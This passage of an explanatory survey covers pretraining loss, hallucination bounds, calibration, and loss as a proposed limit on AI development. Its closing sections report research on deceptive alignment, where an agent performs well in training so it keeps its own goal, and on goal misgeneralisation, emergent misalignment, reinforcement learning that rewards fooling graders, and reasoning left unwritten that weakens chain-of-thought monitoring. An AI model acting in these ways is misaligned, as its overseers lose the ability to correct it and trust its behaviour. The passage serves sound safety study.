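These trends also predicted later models' performance poorly. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the 11 tasks recovered in still larger models, and that one worked example in the prompt stopped or reversed the decline on all of them. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) still finds inverse scaling on 4% to 11% of the problems in the benchmarks it examines. Some of these cases may be due to chance, because in a large enough set of problems, larger models will happen to do worse on a few. Recent models still occasionally make this kind of mistake, as they did on the changed puzzles in Kelly's exam of easy questions.

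Training after pretraining has also made models more truthful. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) rewarded six models for reasoning that agreed with a body of reference text. The models' TruthfulQA scores rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points, but their scores on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, rose by only 2.3. This is probably because models often have the information they need to reject the myths in TruthfulQA, but rewards can't teach them obscure facts they never learned.

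Pretraining does not steadily make a model's answers truer, even in recent models. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested successive versions of OLMo3, an open model, during its training. Their prompts labelled obvious claims as true or false, then asked about surprising ones, such as the claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The model repeatedly switched between labelling claims by whether they were true and by whether they sounded true, while its loss and its scores on common benchmarks looked stable. In a related test, where the model had to do sums instead of continuing a pattern in the earlier answers, accuracy went from 81% to 0% and back to 82% within 40 billion tokens of training, out of trillions. The tests are deliberately simple, and a version that failed one often passed another, but they show that two versions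 of a model with nearly the same loss can differ greatly in how accurately they label surprising truths.

### Facts that appear only once

Models invent plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, such as birthdays and court cases that nobody ever wrote about. Imitation cannot explain these inventions. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a good predictor of text will produce hallucinations even if every statement in its training data is true.

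The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. It assumes that each training document is drawn independently and contains at most one such fact, that plausible falsehoods far outnumber facts, and that, after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In this theorem, calibration means that if we group the statements a model can generate by the probability it gives them, each group makes up the same share of the model's output as of real text.

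The proof has three steps.

1. Some future documents will contain facts that are missing from the training data. To estimate how many, remove one training document at random. The chance that its fact appears in no other document is the share of documents whose fact occurs exactly once. A new document is in almost the same position as the removed one, so this share is a good estimate of how often new text will state an unseen fact.
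2. A calibrated model gives unseen statements, in total, about as much probability as real text does. It could put seen and unseen statements in the same group, but the unseen ones would then get most of the group's probability because there are so many more of them.
3. Nearly all unseen statements are false, and nothing in the data shows which ones are true. Nearly all of that probability therefore goes to falsehoods.

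With n training documents, M the share whose fact occurs once, and r the largest possible ratio of facts to falsehoods, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 3r/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n).

Suppose a model is trained on a million documents about lunches, 20% of which state a fact that occurs only once, and there are a million falsehoods for every fact. At 99% confidence, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.0062, so a perfectly calibrated model invents at least 19.3% of the lunches it reports. If its miscalibration is 5 percentage points, this lower bound drops to 14.3%. The bound can't be much higher in general, because Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates at a rate of at most M.

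A model that exactly matched the distribution of true text would be calibrated and would never state a falsehood, so these errors are not part of the optimum. A finite sample prevents the model from reaching that match, which makes the hallucinations a form of estimation error, in the terms of the first section. With more data about a fixed collection of facts, M eventually goes to zero, but this can be slow if many facts are rare.

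The theorem does not explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or invented references to books, since most real references appear many times in the training text. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may invent references because they lack the capacity to store all the real ones. They also concede that the error rate might be lower for real text, where one document can contain many connected facts.

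A worse fit to the text can make a model's statements truer. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained simple word-pair models on film facts. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to 50%. The bound allows this rate to be lower than the share of facts seen once because miscalibration rose too. They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which moved probability towards facts the models had learned well. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations.

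### Writing is harder than judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, generalised the result to other kinds of error by comparing writing with an easier task. Show a classifier a statement that is, with equal probability, a true one from the training distribution or a falsehood picked at random, and ask which it is. Any language model can serve as this classifier. If there are V true statements and E plausible falsehoods, let it answer "true" whenever the model gives the statement a probability above 1/E. Then

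error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − c,

where c is a measure of miscalibration, the difference between the model's total probability for all statements above the threshold and their share of real text.

The proof adds up the two kinds of misjudgement, whose sum is twice the error rate in judging. Each falsehood above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/E, so the share of falsehoods that the classifier accepts is at most the probability that the model writes one of those accepted falsehoods. The classifier rejects true statements below the threshold, and their share of real text exceeds the model's total probability for everything below the threshold by at most c. That total comes from falsehoods, which count as errors in writing, and from at most V true statements with a probability of at most 1/E each.

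Training on log loss tends to make c small. Kalai and colleagues show that c is the slope of the loss as all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down together. If c is not zero, a simple rescaling would lower the loss, and a flexible model should have learned that rescaling.

For arbitrary facts, they also prove a bound that works when there are fewer falsehoods. Each birthday has only 364 wrong alternatives, too few for Kalai and Vempala's bound to be useful at 99% confidence. Under the new bound, if 20% of 100 million training examples are birthdays that occur once, a calibrated model errs at least 18% of the time. The proof covers training text in which some answers are "I don't know".

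Kalai and colleagues reject the popular claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. A program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. But it would predict text badly, so pretraining would not produce it, and developers have to teach a model to abstain afterwards.

### Why assistants still guess

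According to Kalai and colleagues, the way people grade models discourages them from saying "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this scoring. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). If a model is 60% confident, guessing then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, which is worse than the 0 it would get by abstaining.

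The argument proves what a test-taker who wants the highest score would do, but it does not show how much of today's hallucination comes from benchmarks, or that changing them would help much. The evidence about training rewards is more direct. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes it as an established finding that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards worsens calibration and increases hallucination. Developers can change those rewards on their own, but a model that abstains more will then rank lower on the usual leaderboards.

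Another objection is that models can now look facts up. Kalai and colleagues reply that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing, and that searching does not prevent errors such as miscounting letters. Both points are true, but they leave much of the objection unanswered. A model with a reliable source can easily check whether a birthday is right, which also lowers the minimum on errors in the text it writes. The bound on errors about facts seen once in training is therefore mainly a problem for models that answer from memory.

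### Calibration before and after post-training

Base models are often well calibrated when they answer questions. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured this in more than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, nearly all base models, including the smallest, were close to calibrated when they answered without first writing out their reasoning. Larger models were right more often but no better calibrated.

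Their explanation extends the result of Błasiok and colleagues from the first section. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, it could lower its loss by giving its most likely answer less probability in those cases, and training should produce such an easy improvement. But the model can only improve this way if it can predict, before writing the first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer. It usually can't do this in long mathematical reasoning, and base models that reasoned step by step were badly calibrated on mathematics. They were underconfident, because their most common answer to the easier problems was almost always right even when many of the 50 attempts gave other answers.

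Post-trained models were often overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base model and a version fine-tuned with log loss on example replies were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences between answers, which does not use a proper loss. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) instead finds that fine-tuning on example replies causes most of the harm to calibration and that later reinforcement learning adds little. The two results may be compatible, because log loss encourages calibration only on the text it is computed on. The 2023 study found that calibration suffered more with longer fine-tuning and with unrepresentative artificial examples.

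The gap between post-trained models' confidence and their accuracy can be large. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) measured the average gap on TruthfulQA, then used the base models to correct the post-trained models' confidence.

| Post-trained model | Gap before correction (points) | Gap after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 29.9 | 6.2 |
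| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 47.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 31.0 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 46.2 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 37.6 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 42.5 | 17.0 |

TruthfulQA is an unusually hard test of calibration because its questions were chosen because they attract common myths. A base model that matches the chewing-gum pages perfectly gives 70% to a false answer, so on these questions a model can be calibrated about text without being calibrated about the truth. Still, the correction helped every model, which suggests that post-training caused a good part of the gap.

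Another cause is that post-trained models overrate their own answers, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that these models are significantly less confident in the same answer when the user supplies it.

Developers can reduce hallucinations while keeping a model's confidence accurate. The theorems prove that a calibrated model invents facts, but they define calibration by how often the model writes each statement compared with people's text. In these experiments, a model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often its answers are right. An assistant that says "I don't know" whenever its confidence is below 90% is miscalibrated in the first sense, because people's text contains far fewer such admissions, but it can still be perfectly calibrated in the second.

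### Which errors a lower loss removes

Some false answers come from a poor model. GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, which is 152,643. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted one. Kalai and colleagues also describe a model that predicts each word from only the previous two. After "completely out of", it makes the same prediction whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, so it must be wrong at least half the time if the two are equally common. A better model of the text makes fewer of these errors and has a lower loss for the same reason.

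| Kind of error | What happens as pretraining loss approaches its optimum | What else reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sums, letter counts and grammar | Disappears, if the text itself is right | Step-by-step reasoning |
| Invented rare facts | Disappears, but only with enough data to contain the facts | Abstention, retrieval |
| Popular myths | Remains as common as in similar text | Prompts, post-training |
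| Guesses made to earn a reward | Depends on later training | Rewards that give credit for abstaining |

A developer whose pretraining loss is falling can therefore expect the model to make fewer arithmetic errors and, more slowly, to make up fewer details such as birthdays. The model will repeat myths less often only where it has learned to continue the kind of text that contradicts them.

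## How well does pretraining loss track what large models can do?

AI companies use pretraining loss, measured on text kept out of training, to judge how capable a model will be. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using it to decide when companies should stop building stronger models. The proposal would require loss to track capability closely, even after companies have a reason to make their losses look higher than they are.

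### OpenAI's loss series

OpenAI has tracked this loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured the loss on code from its own software. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the main loss values published by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, and the abilities that appeared with them. The third column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct next token, assuming the losses use natural logarithms.

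| Model | Loss per token | Typical probability of the correct token | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Large advances in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |

The differences look small because they are averages per token. Over a file of 1,000 tokens, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 adds up to 230 nats, so the newer model assigns the actual file a probability about 10^100 times as high as GPT-3.5. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of this improvement comes from understanding what the code does and how much from guessing its formatting and variable names.

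Pachocki argues that benchmarks quickly go out of date because models come to get nearly everything right, while perplexity (the exponential of the loss) has stayed the same measure for years and has reliably predicted new abilities. Soon after OpenAI switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki expects more field-changing abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know which ones and suspects that nobody is testing for them.

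The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI also made many other changes between GPT-3.5 and the newest model, including to how it trains models after pretraining, so we can't tell from the series alone whether the lower loss produced the new abilities.

A smooth fall in loss could nevertheless produce a sudden gain. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a model has a 2% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step. It completes the proof 13% of the time. If the chance of a mistake falls to 1%, it succeeds 37% of the time. A model can also keep failing at tasks with many parts for a long time while it gets better at the parts. KIberblick mentions a test of software work, SWE-CoWork, on which the best coding agents pass nearly two thirds of the individual checks but fully complete only 8 of 101 tasks.

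### When the training text stays the same

Other models provide better evidence for the link than OpenAI's series. Across published models from many developers, average benchmark scores rise almost in a straight line as the models compress fresh text better. Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, also developed in much the same order, with models of different sizes improving fastest on similar tokens when they were at the same perplexity.

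In *LLMs on the Line* (2025), Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied what determines how a model's loss on one kind of text relates to its loss on another, or on benchmark answers. Losses for models pretrained on the same text lay close to a single curve, and changing that text moved models to a different curve. Model size, optimiser settings and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) made little difference. Even models using Mamba, a network design quite unlike the transformer, followed nearly the same curve.

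So a developer who keeps the training text fixed can use the loss to compare designs with some confidence. Comparisons across several years are less reliable, because companies keep changing the training text. One criticism of OpenAI's series is that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code without an equal improvement elsewhere. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called Paloma that can reveal such uneven progress, because it measures how well a model predicts text from each of 546 sources of English and code, including individual Reddit forums.

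The choice of text may matter less than the critics fear. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) measured the perplexity of base models on mixtures of web text, code and miscellaneous material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures correlated strongly and gave similar estimates of how capability was changing. Correlations between the individual datasets inside the mixtures were sometimes weaker. OpenAI's figures resemble a single dataset more than a mixture, because they use one company's code and, as Mowshowitz notes, OpenAI admits that the held-out set is small.

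OpenAI's tokenizer also changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published series may not correct for this. If a model's total loss on a 1,000-token file is 900 nats, its loss per token is 0.90. A tokenizer that fits more text into each token might split the same file into 950 tokens, which would raise the loss per token to about 0.95 even though the model predicts the file equally well. An uncorrected series would therefore understate progress across a switch to such a tokenizer. Ivanov avoided this problem by adjusting the perplexities so that they did not depend on the tokenizer.

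### Equal losses, unequal models

Two models can have the same pretraining loss and still differ in what they can learn afterwards. Hong Liu, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues demonstrated this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022). They used simplified text, much of it generated from known probabilities, so that they could tell when a model had reached the lowest possible loss. They found three ways to change results on later tasks while keeping the loss at that minimum: continuing training after the loss had stopped falling, using larger models, or changing the training algorithm.

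Their explanation is that a network can produce the same probabilities by different internal routes. One network might store something like a table of contexts and continuations, while another computes the continuation from features also useful for other tasks. The pretraining loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for both. Liu and colleagues found that, among models with equal loss, the ones that did better on later tasks lay in flatter parts of the loss landscape, where small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss. They proved that the random noise in ordinary training moves the parameters toward flat solutions, and that in one artificial language the flattest solution is the one that transfers to later tasks.

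Large models trained on human text have presumably not reached their minimum loss, so these experiments don't show how much commercial models with the same loss differ in what they can do. They do explain why the usual link between loss and capability might depend on the training method as well as the loss.

A model with a lower pretraining loss can even perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Jacob Springer and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was the better base model, but after the same instruction training it scored more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining makes the parameters more sensitive to any later change, so fine-tuning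 damages more of what the model has learned.

This is consistent with the finding by Liu's team that longer training produced better models, because in both studies the models that were less sensitive to changes in their parameters did better later. In Liu's experiments the loss had already reached its floor and further training led to flatter solutions, while in Springer's the loss was still falling and sensitivity increased. OLMo-1B is also an extreme case, trained on 2,300 to 3,000 tokens per parameter, more than a hundred times the ratio in the Chinchilla recipe. Springer's result is therefore a warning mainly for developers who train small models on enormous amounts of text.

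Even without any later training, a model's loss can be a poor guide to its score on a particular task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how performance on 46 tasks from an earlier set of scaling experiments changed as pretraining loss fell. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). On others, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to reveal a pattern, or showed no trend. The paper also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as using a different validation set, could change which pattern appeared.

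The 39% is a share of tasks, and loss may still be informative about the other 61%. Performance on a task may depend strongly on loss even if it jumps suddenly, but the jump is hard to predict from small models. Averages over many tasks are smoother than results on single tasks because the irregularities partly cancel. Loss can therefore be a good guide to a model's general ability even when it is a poor guide to whether the model can do a particular task.

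Averaging over tokens can similarly hide errors within a single text. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) uses the continuity of transformers to prove that perplexity can be unsuitable for choosing between models. Because of this continuity, a small change to a long input may hardly alter the model's output, even if it changes the right answer, and the resulting mistake may barely raise perplexity. If a model copies a 10,000-token document and gets one digit wrong, a loss of 7 nats on that digit raises its average loss by only 0.0007 nats.

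### What later training adds

All these comparisons concern pretraining, but the largest gap between loss and capability comes from later training. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to work through a problem in writing before answering. According to KIberblick, Pachocki acknowledges that this training greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its loss curve in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports the examples of this, which use scores from Anthropic's internal index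 of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also have nearly equal losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

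The same table contains some evidence for the link. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both chat models without the reasoning training of o1 and o3, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. One pair proves little, but the pattern is what we would expect if pretraining and reinforcement learning each add to capability and the loss reflects only the gains from pretraining.

Mowshowitz finds the same gap in OpenAI's series. Pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the loss had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2. Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz considers possible but doubtful. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that a faster rise in capability roughly coincided with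 the arrival of reasoning models and more focus on reinforcement learning. The timing fits Kaplan's point, though companies were changing other things at the same time.

### How fast models improve at a fixed loss

Ivanov tried to put a number on the progress that perplexity misses. The sample was 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. For each, Ivanov measured the perplexity of the base model and looked up the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A straight-line formula was then fitted to the data:

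capability score = a − b × log-perplexity of the base model + c × release date.

The coefficient c is the yearly gain in capability among models with the same base perplexity. Its estimated value is 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year in total over the same period, so c is about 52% of that total, with an interval from 35% to 75%. Measuring perplexity on other texts changed the result little. Larger changes to the analysis, such as using only one company's models, moved the result further, but it stayed within the uncertainty range.

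The formula uses perplexity and release date together to account for 90% of the variation in the 19 scores, so that figure doesn't show how well perplexity alone predicts capability. Release date is a proxy for everything that improved over time. Better reinforcement learning is probably a large part of that, but better training text could also contribute if it makes a model more useful without lowering its perplexity on the test text.

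If the estimate holds for the leading companies, freezing perplexity today would let capability rise by about 14 points in two years instead of 27. Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That limit is too strong, because reinforcement learning might run into diminishing returns on a base model that never improves, which would slow progress by more than half. But companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and people into the later stages, which might then improve faster than before.

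Closed models may also behave differently from open ones, as Ivanov stresses. The three Claude Sonnets gained 10 points on Anthropic's index in about eight months at nearly constant loss, which is faster than 6.9 points a year. But Anthropic's index may use a somewhat different scale, and these versions appeared when companies were just beginning to exploit reinforcement learning for reasoning.

### Loss as a limit on development

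Pachocki proposes that developers adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. No company would go beyond a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet a specified milestone, such as having a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Then the next limit would apply. "We must establish a stopping point," The Rupture Brief quotes Pachocki as saying in an interview that December. Pachocki thinks that AI research could have a burst of progress like the one in mathematics as early as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring could hardly keep pace.

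Loss is useful for this purpose because it changes smoothly, every developer already measures it, and it falls with better training methods as well as with larger computers. A limit on computing power alone would miss the improvements in method. Loss is also available before the later stages of training, so it could provide a warning before a product is finished.

A limit needs a number that is comparable across companies, however, and loss is not, because each company measures it on its own code. oaoage reports that Kaplan would therefore compare only the slopes of the curves, but slopes also depend on the test text. Suppose half of the tokens in one company's code are boilerplate that every model predicts perfectly, while another company's code has none. If the rest is equally hard, the first company will report half the loss and half the yearly fall for the same models. Comparing percentage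 changes would remove this distortion, but would not correct for differences in how fast models learn the rest of the code.

A shared set of recent texts would be better, with loss measured per character so that differences between tokenizers do not affect the comparison. Ivanov's measurements show that outsiders can do this for models with published weights. For closed models, an independent evaluator would need access to the base model and a test set that the company could not train on. The Rupture Brief points out that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier, while Kaplan's reply discusses evaluators who work inside the companies.

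Choosing the limit is also difficult because nobody knows how low the loss can go, a weakness that Pachocki acknowledges. Suppose the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.68 would then halve the excess above the floor. By the scaling formula for language models, that would take nearly 50 times as much computation with unchanged methods. If the floor is 0.30, the same reduction cuts the excess by only 17% and takes about three times as much computation. These figures are only illustrative, because the formula was fitted to other text and older models, but they show that equal reductions in loss can differ greatly in difficulty, and perhaps in how much they improve capability.

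Companies could also satisfy a limit without holding back capability, because developers can shift the loss by changing how they set up training or format the test. oaoage lists this as Kaplan's second drawback. Ivanov gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any test text that contains a Z, but it could be extremely capable.

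A less obvious trick is to flatten a model's probabilities, which raises its loss without changing which continuation it ranks first. Suppose a model always gives one of two continuations a 90% probability, and that continuation is correct 90% of the time. If the developer lowers the 90% probability to 60%, the average loss rises from 0.325 to 0.551. An inspector could catch this by rescaling the probabilities and measuring the loss again. An inspector would find it much harder to detect a company that left useful text out of pretraining and taught the material in a later stage, because companies have legitimate reasons to divide training in many different ways.

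Until now developers have wanted low losses, so they have had little reason to hide progress from their own measurements. Under a binding limit on loss, they would want the reported loss to be high. The correlation observed so far between loss and capability may not hold under such a limit, for the same reason that a reward model becomes less reliable when training optimises against it.

Kaplan's third drawback is that if a rule limits only pretraining, companies can continue to improve their models through reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". The worry is plausible, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader scores highly, including ways of fooling the grader. This would be a decisive objection to a limit on loss alone. Pachocki's proposal includes other measurements, so whether the objection applies to it depends largely on what they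 are. According to oaoage, Kaplan wants to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Capability and safety

These studies compare loss with what models can do, and none shows that a lower loss makes a model safer. Pachocki's limits are based on the opposite expectation, that models with lower losses will need better oversight than companies can provide today.

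There is some evidence that lower loss makes models harder to oversee by reading their written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues that models built on base models with lower perplexity can do more reasoning without writing it out, which leaves less for a human or automatic monitor to read. This does not mean the model is hiding anything, but a monitor that reads only the written reasoning would be less likely to notice if it were.

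## Can a model reach a low loss while pursuing a different goal?

The training loss depends only on a model's outputs, so two models that answer the training examples the same way get the same loss, even if they would behave differently on other inputs. In most cases, the result is an error on an unfamiliar input. It can be worse if the model has a goal, because a capable model with the wrong goal will work effectively towards something its developers didn't want.

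### Many goals, one behaviour

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known argument that training could produce such a system. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A route planner fits this definition, but a bottle cap doesn't, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything. The paper uses "mesa-optimiser" for a trained model that is itself an optimiser.

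1. Training chooses parameters by the outputs they produce on the training data. If O is the training objective (for example, minus the loss) and π_θ is the behaviour of a model with parameters θ, training looks for the θ with the highest E[O(π_θ)].
2. The trained model may be an optimiser with its own objective, O′. Its behaviour π_θ is then whatever scores best on O′. Training puts pressure on O′ only through this behaviour.
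3. Several objectives can lead to the same behaviour in training. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then call for the same actions in every training maze.
4. The loss is therefore the same for both goals, and other features of the training process determine which one the agent acquires.
5. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the goals call for different actions. An agent that learned to reach red things will use all its skill at mazes to get to the wrong place.

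The steps about training are hard to dispute. Whether trained networks are optimisers in this sense is much less certain, and Hubinger and colleagues say that the conditions for it are very poorly understood. The argument also shows only that a mismatch is possible, though they give some informal reasons to think it is likely. More wrong objectives than right ones fit the training data, and some of the wrong ones are simpler. A wrong objective can also save computation. For example, a child who cared only about having descendants would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much more computation than disliking pain.

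Training may fail to select the right goal even when the data contain enough information to identify it. In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward comes when the lamp lights up. The delay shows that the reward depends on the lamp, not the button. But an agent that values button presses and one that values light both press the button as often as they can, so they get the same reward.

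### Performing well in order to be kept

The agent that seeks red things performs well because its goal happens to match the right one. Hubinger and colleagues also describe what they call deceptive alignment, in which a model performs well because it expects training to change it if it doesn't.

In one example, an agent moves around a small grid for five episodes. The training objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training can modify the agent after each of the first two episodes, but not later. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training changes its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B three times, it keeps its goal and reaches B three times. The second plan serves the agent's own objective better and also gives a perfect training loss.

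This requires the agent to care about later episodes. If it values each episode at less than about 68% of the one before, it does better by going to B at once. Hubinger and colleagues list this concern for the future as one of three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model must also know enough about the training objective to satisfy it and expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

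Developers could expose and correct an agent that seeks red things by adding a few blue doors to the training mazes. A deceptive agent would go through the blue doors too, so a more varied training set would not reveal its goal. A held-out test would not reveal it either if the agent could recognise it as a test.

Some writers use "inner misalignment" more loosely, for any failure of a trained model to reach the optimum of its training objective. This makes every approximation, estimation or optimisation error a case of misalignment. A harmless program that forecasts a 45% chance of rain every day would count as misaligned because it has substantial excess risk, even though it has no goal. The definition would also count a deceptive model as aligned if it had no excess risk on the training distribution, which is possible.

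### The coin at the end of the level

The first experimental demonstrations of a wrong learned goal used small networks that played video games. In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on randomly generated levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

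The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, as opposed to a failure of capability, in which an agent gets stuck or dies. To find out what the agent was heading for, they replaced the wall at the end of the level with one it could pass through. The agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there, so it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. The critic, a second network that estimates future reward and guides the agent's training, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, so the same reward had taught the agent and the critic different substitutes for the coin.

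A success rate alone can hide the fact that an agent is pursuing a different goal. Another paper, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment, and the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. An agent that ignored the coin would have got it by accident in 55.50% of them. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did far better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. At the accident rate above, an agent that ignores the coin would miss it in nearly half of those levels, losing only about 1% of its total reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another team placed the coins across the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. Other games needed more variety. An agent trained to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze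 kept relying on location until the cheese appeared across quite a large region.

These experiments do not show that the agent was an optimiser, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge. They define goals by behaviour. Under their definition, an agent has undergone goal misgeneralisation if it gets little reward in a new setting and its actions are easier to predict by modelling it as pursuing some goal than by using a model without goals. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. The agent may never have learned to recognise coins, since doing so would not have raised its reward.

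### A narrow lesson that spreads

Training a language model on one kind of bad behaviour can produce many others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes. The models then also gave toxic or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions.

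*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models. It did not appear when the examples contained secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational. The educational examples show that insecure code alone does not cause the effect, which depends on whether the assistant appears to be harming the person who asked for help.

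A model could have learned to write bad code without changing in any other way. Anna Soligo and colleagues later investigated why models don't learn this narrowly, using training data such as bad medical advice. They trained a model to give bad advice only about medicine by adding a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, training led to general misalignment. The general solution reached a lower training loss than the narrow one and was less sensitive to small changes in the parameters.

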